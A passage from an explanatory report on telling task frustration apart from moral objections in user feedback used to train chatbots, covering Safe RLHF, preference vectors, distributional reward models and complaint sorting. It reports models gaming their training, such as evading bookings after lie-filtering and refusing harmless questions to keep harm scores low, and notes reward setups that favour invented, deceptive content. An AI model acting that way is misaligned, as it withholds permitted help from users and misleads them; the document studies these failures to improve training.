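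When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the model largely stopped lying about bookings and more strongly discouraged users from making them. It told one user who wanted a film festival pass that watching subtitles can be tiring and that a trailer might be a better start. The filter had removed the most obvious lies, but users still rated bad news poorly, and the model learned a less obvious way to avoid delivering it.

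## Reward models that score performance and acceptability separately

Meta relied on a separate safety reward when it trained on heart reactions, because users rarely leave a heart on a refusal. Other researchers use separate models from the start, one to estimate how well a response does the task and another to estimate whether it is acceptable. This is easiest when the developer knows which question each rater answered. Otherwise, the developer has to infer from the judgments that people used different criteria.

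### A reward model and a cost model

Dai and colleagues collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harm for Safe RLHF, a method that trains a separate model on each. The reward model R scores how helpful a response is and is trained only on the helpfulness comparisons, with the standard loss for preference data.

The cost model C scores harm, so a higher number is worse. It learns from the harm comparisons and from the raters' labels of each response as safe or unsafe. For a pair in which response a is more harmful than response b, the loss is

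−log sigmoid(C(a) − C(b)) − log sigmoid(s(a) × C(a)) − log sigmoid(s(b) × C(b)),

where s is +1 for a response labeled harmful and −1 for one labeled harmless. The first term puts the two responses in order. The other two push the cost of harmful responses above zero and the cost of harmless ones below it. Zero is the cost of an imaginary response exactly on the border between safe and unsafe.

The cost model can mark both emails in a pair as unacceptable if both are deceptive, because it has a zero point that ordinary comparisons can't supply. In the first round of training, the cost model matched the raters' safe-or-unsafe labels for 95.6% of test responses and their harm rankings for 74.5% of pairs.

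The language model then learns to write the most helpful responses it can while keeping harm below a limit:

maximize the average of R, subject to (average of C) + d ≤ 0.

The number d sets how strict the limit is. It was 0 in the first round, so the average response only had to reach the border of safety, and 3 in the next two, so the average cost had to be −3 or lower. Dai and colleagues would have preferred to require every response to be safe, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average instead. Nine answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 15 average −0.3, which meets the first round's limit. Even when moral objections have their own model, then, an objection to one answer can be offset by the scores of the others.

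To enforce the limit, training uses a multiplier, λ, which can't be negative. The language model's parameters change to make the following expression smaller, while λ changes to make it larger:

−(average of R) + λ × ((average of C) + d).

In effect, each response earns R − λC. The multiplier follows the rule

log(new λ) = log(old λ) + α × (old λ) × ((average of C) + d),

where α is a small step size. When the responses are too harmful on average, λ rises and harm counts for more. When they are within the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more.

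Suppose a moving email about an invented child has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while an honest but duller one has a reward of 2 and a cost of −2. The first scores 3 − 2λ and the second scores 2 + 2λ, so the dishonest email scores higher whenever λ is below 0.25. Since λ depends on the average cost over all prompts, whether training favors the dishonest email depends partly on how harmful the chatbot's answers to unrelated prompts are.

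### Compared with one overall preference

After three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of Alpaca-7B's responses that raters labeled harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Raters also judged the final model considerably more helpful than the original.

To test the effect of the separation, Dai and colleagues also trained a model in the usual way on the single overall preferences they had collected. It became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved significantly less than under Safe RLHF. This is the most direct evidence that separate scores help, but the two methods differed in several ways, including the question put to raters, how well the raters agreed, the safety labels and the multiplier.

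Two other comparisons suggest that how the scores are combined matters too. The researchers kept both models but replaced the adjustable multiplier with a fixed weight on harm, trying seven values from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the multiplier. Using a plain safety classifier's output as the harm score also reduced harm much less.

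Separate reward and cost scores can roughly distinguish paid raters' frustration with a draft from their moral objections to it, which a single score can't do. A clumsy but honest email gets a low reward and a low cost, while a skilful lie gets a high reward and, if the rater counts lying as harm, a high cost. The developer can then ask for better writing in the first case and a different approach in the second.

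The scheme works less well for refusals. The woman who asked about wine and her antidepressant may think it wrong to withhold the answer, but a polite refusal poses no risk in any of the 14 harm categories. Her moral objection can therefore only lower the helpfulness score, where it looks the same as frustration. It also has less effect there, because the refusal helps keep the average cost within the limit.

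Safe RLHF also depends on raters judging performance and acceptability separately. A user's thumbs-down doesn't show which one the user was judging, so the developer doesn't know which of the two models to train on it.

### Later versions and newer models

In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) retested Safe RLHF on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Mistral models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They compared it with their own method, which trains four copies of a model: one to be helpful, one unhelpful, one harmless and one harmful. Subtracting the unhelpful copy's parameters from the helpful copy's gives a "preference vector" for helpfulness, and subtracting the harmful copy's from the harmless copy's gives one for harmlessness. The developer adds both vectors to the starting model's parameters and can change either vector's weight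 without further training.

The table also includes Reward Soup, which trains a separate model on each criterion and then merges the models, and BFPO, which combines the two criteria into one ranking before training. The first column gives the share of harmless factual questions that each model refused. The other columns show how often people ranked the model's responses above those of a rival method.

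| Method | Refused harmless questions | Won on helpfulness | Won on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 21.2% | 31.8% | 55.0% |
| Reward Soup | 18.9% | 38.4% | 58.6% |
| Preference vectors | 10.1% | 77.5% | 52.2% |
| BFPO | 6.5% | 52.3% | 34.1% |

The human evaluation was small, with ten sets of ten questions and a few participants per question. Still, the only method here that merged the criteria before training was clearly the worst on harmlessness, which fits Dai's result. The table also shows that Safe RLHF refused about one harmless question in five, a drawback that doesn't appear in Dai's averages. Each refusal would frustrate a user, and some users would also think it wrong.

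Separate scores probably don't cause the excess refusals by themselves. Liang and colleagues built their vectors with direct preference optimization, which trains on the comparisons without a reward model. When they used reinforcement learning instead, the 8-billion-parameter Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions rose from 10.1% to 69.8%, and its harmlessness score rose from 3.3 to 5.9. They suspect that the model learned to exploit the harm score during reinforcement learning, since refusing is an easy way to keep that score low.

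They also tried adding honesty as a separate criterion. This could help with lies, which Anthropic's instructions and Dai's categories can only treat as a matter of helpfulness or harm. On the smallest Llama, a vector for honesty raised the honesty score from −1.17 to 0.35 and reduced harmlessness only slightly, from 3.59 to 3.37. But the training data defined honesty as recognizing the limits of one's knowledge and expressing uncertainty, so a model could do that well and still invent a child when a charity asks for a moving story.

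Other work has mostly changed how the limit operates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains the model against a pessimistic estimate of its harm, so that it is more likely to pass a final safety test. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trades reward against cost as the model writes its answer. Neither changes what the two scores mean. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the Safe RLHF project's own reward and cost models to train a language model with 70 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

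The closest thing to a test on a large commercial system is OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). Older training taught models to comply or refuse based on the request, while the newer training scores the response. Its reward penalizes unsafe content in proportion to its severity and credits both direct answers and indirect help, such as a safe alternative. In production, GPT-5, trained this way, was safer and substantially more helpful than the older o3 on requests that could serve good or bad ends, and its remaining failures were less severe. The two models differ in many other ways, but OpenAI reports that controlled experiments also favored the new training.

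Grading severity allows a criminal answer to be penalized more than a distasteful one, a distinction that comparisons lose. It should also reduce both complaints about needless refusals, provided that partial answers make clear what they leave out. But the grades concern safety, presumably as OpenAI's policies define it, so a user who objects to a lie that breaks no policy would be no better represented than before.

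### Two heads and an adversary

Dai's raters answered both questions about the same responses, so each model learned from every kind of prompt. Many datasets, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF, lack this overlap. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested whether a better design could make up for the missing combinations.

They compared three reward models, all of which receive the rater's criterion during training:

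- The base model treats the criterion as one more input to a single network.
- The two-headed model first turns the prompt and response into a shared representation without seeing the criterion. It then passes this to one of two small networks, or heads, one of which scores helpfulness and the other harmlessness.
- The adversarial model adds a third small network, which tries to guess the criterion from the shared representation.

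The adversarial model is meant to stop the heads from relying on the topic. The guessing network learns to reduce its own error, while the rest of the model learns to minimize

(error in predicting raters' choices) − λ × (error of the guessing network).

The researchers set λ, a fixed weight, to 1. If the criterion can't be guessed from a representation, that representation should contain little information about the type of prompt, because criterion and prompt type are correlated in the training data.

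Each model learned from 30,000 comparisons. The table shows how often each model predicted the choice correctly on mismatched test cases, such as judging harm on an innocent request.

| Training cases in which criterion matched prompt type | Base | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
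| 60% | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |

When the type of prompt fully determined the criterion, all three models scored just below 55%, little better than guessing, and the more elaborate designs did no better than the base model. With only matched cases, the harmlessness head is never trained on an innocent request. Many different scoring rules would fit its training data but give different scores to the invented child in an ordinary fundraising email, and the data provide no basis for choosing among them. The adversary can only remove information from the representation, so it can't supply the missing judgments. It may even remove something useful, because whether a request is malicious bears on whether answering it is harmful.

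A small amount of mismatched data changed this. With 10% of cases mismatched, or about 3,000 comparisons, the adversarial model gained more than five points and the base model gained one. With 20% mismatched, the adversarial model did better than the base model did with an even mix. A developer who can collect only a few extra judgments should therefore collect them on unusual combinations, such as the honesty of answers to everyday requests, and use a design that improves the most from them.

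Even the best figure, 63.7%, is modest, partly because of the labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues created the mismatched labels using GPT-3.5, which agreed with the original raters only 63% of the time when told to judge by those raters' criterion.

The instructions also mixed harm with unhelpfulness. Those given to GPT-3.5 for judging harm listed "inappropriate and unhelpful" responses as an example, so a useless answer could count as harmful. Its instructions for judging helpfulness, like those Anthropic gave its workers, treated lying as unhelpful. Two heads trained on such labels learn the distinction that the instructions draw, which only partly matches the one between task frustration and moral objection.

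### Predicting a spread of scores

All the methods so far need a record of the criterion. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning for data without that record. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each response to represent how much judgments vary with the hidden context. The range doesn't represent uncertainty from having too little data, so it needn't shrink as more comparisons are added.

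The first version predicts a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, for each response. When a rater prefers response a to response b, the loss is

−log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)).

Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. The whole expression inside the logarithm is the chance that a score drawn from a's range beats one drawn from b's. The second version, called categorical, has no bell curve. It assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1, and its loss is

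−log Σᵢ Σⱼ p(uᵢ | a) × p(uⱼ | b) × w(i, j),

where w is 1 if score uᵢ is higher than uⱼ, one half if they are equal and 0 if it is lower. Again, the sum is the chance that a beats b.

The three emails from the earlier worked example show how comparisons can reveal a spread. The skilful but objectionable email A beat the acceptable B in 70% of judgments and the useless C in 70%, while B always beat C. Single scores couldn't reproduce this pattern. Suppose instead that A has a mean of 5.2 and a standard deviation of 10, while B and C have means of 0.4 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1. The model predicts that A beats B 68% of the time and C 70% of the time, and that B almost always beats C.

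A cautious developer can use the spread by ranking responses on a low quantile instead of the mean. The 1% quantile is the score that only 1% of a response's range falls below. For the three emails, it is about −18.1 for A, 0.2 for B and −0.2 for C. The order becomes B, C, A, which matches the objectors' ranking, although they supplied only 30% of the judgments.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on reward models built from Llama 2 7B and trained on their relabeled version of HH-RLHF. They used 187 adversarial prompts, each paired with one safe and one harmful response from ChatGPT or Claude. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher and how often it picked the more helpful response to ordinary prompts.

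| Reward model | Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

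Predicting a spread did not help by itself, since both versions did worse than the standard model when answers were ranked by their mean scores. The improvement came from ranking answers by a low quantile instead. With this ranking, the categorical model reduced failures from about 47 prompts to 25 compared with the standard model trained on the same data, and its helpfulness accuracy was two points lower. The model trained only on harmlessness failed on seven prompts, but it identified the more helpful answer no better than chance.

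The method also gives a measure of how much hidden context a dataset contains:

r² = (variance of the mean scores) / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within each response's range).

An r² of 1 would mean that the text of the response accounts for all the variation in how people value it. For the version with a mean and a spread, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. For the categorical version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both versions, the lower r² on the combined data indicated that something was missing from it. But 0.53 is the figure for the combined data in the first version and for the harmlessness data alone in the second, so an r² means little unless it is compared with others from the same version.

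A low r² also doesn't show what is missing. A joke that some people love and others find tiresome gets a wide range of scores, as does an email that some admire and others think dishonest. The cautious ranking penalizes both. It could also penalize a refusal, since raters who judge helpfulness dislike it and raters who judge harm approve of it. On the 187 prompts, the harmful answers usually scored worse at the low end, but the loss doesn't guarantee this.

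The relabeling also helped the method. In the original data, the prompt indicated which criterion the rater had used, so a model that predicts a range of scores would presumably show little spread even though raters had used two criteria. Moral objections could go undetected in chat logs for the same reason, because people's aims also shape their prompts. The spread reveals a disagreement only if people with different criteria judge similar exchanges.

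### Many reward models instead of one

Another way to handle unlabeled criteria is to train many reward models that each fit a different part of the data. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, look for models that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other candidate gets all the same comparisons right and at least one more. Their method works as follows:

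1. Create a pool of candidate reward models that differ at random.
2. Put the comparisons in random order. Keep only the candidates that get the first one right, then only those that also get the second right, and so on until one candidate is left. If every remaining candidate gets a comparison wrong, skip it.
3. Repeat with new random orders to fill the next pool, then make small random changes to the winners and start again.

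A comparison near the start of an order has far more influence than one near the end, so an order that happens to begin with moral judgments will select a model that respects them, even if most of the data concern performance. A standard reward model would average the moral and performance judgments instead.

The researchers prove that, without noise, the best model for each group of like-minded raters is Pareto-optimal. But a Pareto-optimal model isn't necessarily the best for any group, so some models in the final pool may match no rater's criterion. Real data are also noisy, and an order that begins with a misclick will favor a model that agrees with it.

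On the same test of adversarial prompts, the pool's average score was higher for the harmful response 17.6% of the time, compared with 32.1% for the categorical model's mean. Ranking by the 10th percentile across the pool lowered this to 15.0%, close to the cautious categorical model's 13.4%. If both tests used the same 187 pairs, the difference is three of them. Helpfulness accuracy was also nearly the same, at 65.7%. The new method needs less computation, though, because it changes only the last layer of an existing reward model, which takes less than an hour on one graphics processor.

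Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also point out a limit of predicting a separate range for each item. Suppose a chatbot's first two replies each offend a third of users. It matters whether both replies offended the same people, but two separate ranges can't show that. A pool of complete reward models can show it because each model scores both replies by a consistent standard.

This consistency might also help to separate frustration from objection. In a simple simulation with two groups, the researchers used a few additional preferences from each group to pick the model that suited it, and recovered both groups' rankings. They didn't try this with the language data, where they used only averages and percentiles. A developer could collect some judgments that raters had marked as moral and choose the model in the pool that best agrees with them. This would again require labels, but for far fewer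 judgments.

### Looking for what people share

Lin and Brown assume that everyone rejects the same unsafe behavior, so they look for agreement among users rather than disagreement. Their method learns a set of skills from the crowd's preferences. Each skill reflects some users' goals, and all of them respect the shared limits. A controller then learns to combine the skills for a new task, using only a reward for completing it. In simulated movement tasks, the method greatly reduced unsafe behavior without any explicit safety signal and performed the tasks about as well as methods that had the true safety signal. Lin and Brown ran only a preliminary test on a task resembling language generation.

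The same approach could tell frustration from moral objection if frustration varied from user to user and moral objections were universal. But everyone dislikes an email that misspells the charity's name, and only some people object to one that invents a child. The shared part of their preferences would therefore include the dislike of the misspelling, and the objection to the lie would look like a personal taste. Lin and Brown acknowledge that there is more than one way to divide preferences into a shared part and a personal part.

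## Sorting complaints by reason before they are used

A company with separate models of performance and acceptability has to decide which one each thumbs-down should train. Sorting the complaints by reason would tell it. Researchers and developers already sort complaints for other purposes, usually in four steps:

1. Find the ratings or messages that express dissatisfaction.
2. Write a list of categories, or adopt an existing one.
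3. Have a language model assign each case to a category.
4. Compare a sample of the assignments with people's labels.

The list of categories limits what the sorting can find. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a study of an assistant that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A language model graded 220 test conversations on intent, brand voice and personalization, and could add a note about any suspected bug. In 114 notes it described a fault in the shopping cart or in the confirmation of an order, and it marked down 113 of those conversations for brand voice. It had no suitable category for such faults. Without a category for moral objections, they would presumably end up in the vaguest available one too.

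### What the categories cover

*TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes a system that finds dissatisfied users of an AI agent and traces each complaint to a fault in the agent's instructions, tools or reference documents. It looks for eight signals: corrections, attempts to repair a misunderstanding, failed tool calls, requests for clarification, negative sentiment, repetition, drift away from the user's aim, and giving up. A user with a moral objection could produce most of these signals, but the system has no category for moral objections.

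The system multiplies the language model's confidence in each signal by a weight, and normally sends a conversation for diagnosis if the highest result is at least 0.7. Negative sentiment has a weight of 0.5, so "This is disgusting" can't reach the threshold by sentiment alone. "No, don't make up a child" would probably count as a correction, which has a weight of 1. The diagnosis might then be a gap in the agent's instructions, and a new rule against inventing people would be a sensible fix. But the company's records would show a faulty prompt rather than an objection.

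Zhao and colleagues tested the detector on 75 synthetic conversations, 60 of them with a dissatisfied user, and it classified all 75 correctly. A bare prompt to check whether the user was dissatisfied did too, so the test was too easy to show whether the eight categories help with detection.

Dissatisfaction is much harder to detect in real users' messages. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested detection methods on 824 English messages from ChatGPT users who had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. About 17.8% of the messages followed such an answer, including one that was just "SHORTER" and another that was just "5 more". The researchers scored each method by its precision averaged over different levels of recall, where guessing would also get about 17.8%. GPT-5.1 got 25.9% from the user's message alone, and the best method got 33.2%.

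In *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked 107 people to pick out dissatisfying answers from their own chats and to choose the reasons from seven categories. One category, "Content Ethics and Integrity", is fairly close to moral objection. It covers unlawful, unethical, harmful or biased content, and "Refusal to Answer" is a separate category. Saito and colleagues used these data but merged all seven categories into one label. They define dissatisfaction as a reaction to an answer that doesn't meet the user's intent, preferences or needs.

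Even the original categories would probably miss the charity worker's objection. Kim and colleagues place fabricated content under accuracy, and flattery under accuracy or under format and attitude. Dishonesty can therefore be classed as poor performance even when users choose the category themselves.

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapted nine categories of dissatisfaction that GPT-4 had derived from conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down. The categories include factual errors, insufficient detail, poor style and ignored requests, but none covers moral objections. GPT-4's labels for dissatisfaction agreed moderately with people's (a kappa of 0.50), about as well as people agreed with each other.

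### Guessing why people clicked

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, ran a public website where a language model comments on research papers. Users downvoted 283 of its comments. Gemini 3 Flash then read each of these comments alongside the paper and chose the likely reason for the downvote.

| Likely reason for the downvote | Share |
|---|---|
| The comment flagged something that wasn't a problem | 38.5% |
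| The comment was right, but the author dismissed it | 22.3% |
| The comment was trivial | 17.3% |
| The comment demanded an unreasonable amount of detail | 15.2% |
| The comment was about text garbled in file conversion | 6.4% |
| Unclear | 0.4% |

This list has no moral category either. A researcher who resented a groundless hint of misconduct would presumably count under the first reason.

Nguyen and colleagues checked 26 of the labels by hand and agreed with 23. They compared the comments with the papers, which tests whether Gemini judged the comments correctly but not whether it identified the users' reasons, which they acknowledge they never observed. In the 22.3% category, for example, knowing that a comment was right doesn't explain why someone disliked it. One person may also have skewed the shares, because a single paper drew 41 of the downvotes. Without that paper, the top category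 falls to 33.9%.

### Lists that include ethics

Adding a moral category to a sorting prompt takes one line. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) uses a prompt for sorting app reviews that lists "Ethical concerns" beside bugs and slow performance, and a review can go into several categories at once. Deciding which complaints belong in the moral category is harder. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), which codes Reddit posts about chatbots, has one label for frustration at refusals and restrictions and another for ethical concerns. But the ethical label also covers policy concerns about usage limits, so it could include a post from someone who is merely annoyed at running out of messages.

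*LLM Use for Mental Health* (2025) put 3.22% of the opinions it extracted from social media under ethics, a category that combines privacy, content moderation, bias and the morality of using chatbots for mental health at all. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) sorted 575,000 posts about AI harms and allowed several labels per post. It counted 259,820 posts under user frustration, 73,815 under privacy, 70,157 under bias and 45,170 under misleading content and deception. People evidently raise moral complaints about AI in public, but these figures can't show how common such complaints are among thumbs-down ratings, because people's reasons for posting differ from their reasons for clicking a rating.

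### A worked audit

In a hypothetical audit, a company has 10,000 thumbs-down cases, of which 300 are moral objections. Its classifier catches 80% of the objections and wrongly flags 5% of the other cases.

| | Moral objection | Other complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 485 | 725 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 9,215 | 9,275 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Only 240 of the 725 flags are correct, a precision of 33%. The classifier is fairly accurate on each type of complaint, but there are so many other complaints that the 5% it wrongly flags outnumber the moral objections it catches.

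The company sees that 7.25% of cases have a flag. If it knows the two error rates, it can work back to the true share, because

share flagged = catch rate × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share).

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)
= (0.0725 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.03.

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a 1978 formula for using the results of an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for language models that act as judges.

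The correction recovers the total of 300 but doesn't change any individual label. The formula uses only the number of flags, so it can show that about 485 are wrong but not which ones. If the company trained its acceptability model on all 725, two thirds of the examples would be ordinary failures, and the chatbot might learn to avoid acceptable tasks that it had merely done badly. Someone could find the wrong flags by reading the 725 flagged cases, which is much less work than reading all 10,000, but this would not find the 60 missed objections.

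Even the corrected total depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 6%, the same 725 flags would mean that 1.7% of complaints were moral, and if it were 4%, they would mean that 4.3% were. The catch rate matters less, because changing it to 70% or 90% moves the estimate only to 3.5% or 2.6%, respectively.

To measure a false-alarm rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, the company would need to label about 1,800 non-moral complaints by hand. A random sample of 1,900 cases would include about that many, along with about 56 moral objections. Counting the objections in that sample would estimate their share to within about 0.8 points, which is more precise than the classifier's corrected estimate. For a single batch, the classifier is therefore more useful for finding cases to read than for measuring how common objections are.

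The company could reuse the measured error rates on later batches if those rates stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) makes this kind of assumption when it estimates how often peer reviewers raise similar points. Its sample for measuring the classifier's errors contained no pairs of human reviewers, so it assumes that the error rates carry over to them, which it calls "plausible but untested". The company's false-alarm rate could easily change if a chatbot update introduces a new kind of failure.

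The formula can also give impossible answers. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the estimate is negative whenever the share flagged is below the false-alarm rate. In this audit, 400 flags would imply that −1.3% of complaints were moral. The formula can't help if the classifier never flags anything. Zhang and colleagues found that the coffee assistant's automatic pass-or-fail check passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

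### One question, a written reason or a guess

A company can avoid some of this guesswork by asking users whether the answer would have been fine if it had been done better. A charity worker who disliked only the prose would say yes, and one who objected to the invented child would say no. After a refusal, the company could ask whether the chatbot was right to decline. The restaurant owner might say that it was, even though he was annoyed.

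This question is untested, and the evidence on how much it would burden users is indirect. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites a 2019 finding that offering users a set of options is among the most helpful ways to repair a failed exchange, although it clutters the interface. Those options help the user get an answer, whereas a question about reasons mainly helps the company. Kim and colleagues found that users often did nothing about a dissatisfying answer, even when fixing it would have benefited them, and that 72% of the problems they did try to fix remained unresolved. Many users would probably skip a question that doesn't help them.

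Few users would see a question that follows a vote. On the paper-review website, users voted on just 2.5% of the comments. To limit the burden, a company could question a random one in twenty of the people who click thumbs-down. Their answers would also be better labels for measuring a classifier's errors, because they would give the users' own reasons rather than an annotator's reading of the chat. However, people with a moral objection may be more willing to answer, which would make objections look more common than they are.

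Written reasons contain more detail, and people will give them if they are paid. In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) had 776 people each talk to a voice assistant for ten minutes, rate it and explain their ratings, and 741 left written feedback. Unpaid users write much less. Most people in the 2023 survey of ChatGPT users had never written a comment.

The reasons people write down may not be the ones that determined their ratings. Gan and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to find dissatisfied comments and sort them into 25 categories it wrote. The most common complaint was robotic speech, in 42.8% of dissatisfied cases. Yet ratings of naturalness had the weakest correlation with overall satisfaction (0.63), while ratings of how well the assistant helped with the task had the strongest (0.78). People may mention whatever is easiest to describe. Or perhaps nearly all the assistants sounded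 robotic, so the voice annoyed people but didn't explain why they rated one assistant above another. Either way, counting written reasons is a poor measure of how much each one affected the ratings.

A written reason can still show what to change. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 summarize what each dissatisfied user wanted, then used the summary as a checklist for comparing answers. Without the checklist, GPT-4 often preferred answers that ignored the user's wishes. They also added an instruction that new answers be safe, because some users wanted harmful content.

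Developers can also train models directly on users' written comments. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) proposes a method for this, which would preserve a comment like "use a real family" instead of turning it into a low score. But *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained on written criticism may learn to follow it even when it is wrong, such as when a user angrily criticizes a justified refusal.

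Inferring the reason from the conversation takes no effort from users and covers people who never click a feedback button. Shi and colleagues found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 12.8% of multi-turn conversations, far above the voting rate on the paper-review website, though the two figures count different things. The weakness of this method is accuracy, and more context doesn't always help. When Saito and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the chatbot's answer as well as the user's reply, its score fell from 25.9% to 19.9%, barely above guessing. It sometimes misclassified an ordinary change of subject as dissatisfaction.

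*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared answers that a language model revised using the user's feedback with answers it revised from the conversation alone. It concludes that feedback contains information a language model can't find by itself. A moral objection may be an extreme case of this, because two users can read the same email about an invented child and only one of them minds.

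A company could combine the methods by inferring the reason for a complaint when the answer clearly has only one kind of fault, and asking a sample of users when the answer is both badly done and objectionable. It should also ask some users in the apparently clear cases, to find out how often the inference is wrong.

### A matched-response test

Sorting complaints helps only if the resulting reward model keeps performance and acceptability apart. A developer can test this with responses edited to differ in one respect at a time.

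Suppose the prompt asks for a fundraising email and includes notes on one real family who have agreed to appear in it. The developer writes four drafts. Two tell the family's story, one skilfully and the other so clumsily that it doesn't ask for money until the fifth paragraph. The other two match them sentence by sentence but present an invented child as real. The drafts should be about equally long, and the invented story should be no sadder than the real one, so that inventing the child doesn't also make the email more moving.

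The invented scores below show the result for a model that scores helpfulness and harm separately, where a harm score above zero means unacceptable.

| Draft | Helpfulness | Harm, if the model separates them | Harm, if the model confuses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilful, honest | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| Clumsy, honest | 1 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Skilful, invented child | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Clumsy, invented child | 1 | 2 | 4.5 |

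In the last column, clumsy writing alone adds 2.5 to the harm score and makes an honest email count as unacceptable, which would show confusion between poor writing and harm. It would also show confusion if inventing the child lowered the helpfulness score even though the email did the task equally well. The developer would have to define helpfulness without honesty before training, because lying counts as unhelpful in many existing datasets.

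One set of drafts proves little, so the test needs many prompts. It also needs neutral edits, such as a change of name, to show how much the scores move when nothing important has changed. People should rate the drafts too, since the maze game suggests that a reward model could learn some of this confusion from its raters. If clumsy writing affects the model's harm scores more than it affects people's harm ratings, some of the confusion comes from the model itself.

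Someone also has to check the edits. Nguyen and colleagues used language models to insert errors into research papers and to filter out edits that looked like typos or weren't errors. They then checked 40 of the remaining edits by hand and judged 33 to be valid errors, 2 not to be errors and 5 ambiguous. A similar failure rate here could hide a small effect or create a false one.

Refusals would be poor test material because replacing an answer with a refusal changes both how useful the response is and how ethical people find it. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the type of response accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found it, while whether the user's purpose was harmless or harmful accounted for 0.04%.

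A reward model that gives only one score has to be tested differently. Clumsy writing and dishonesty should both lower the score, so a drop after either edit doesn't show that the model confuses the two. The developer can still compare the skilful dishonest email with the clumsy honest one to see whether better prose outweighs the lie. If the dishonest email scores higher, training on that score will favor well-written deception over an honest draft that only needed editing.
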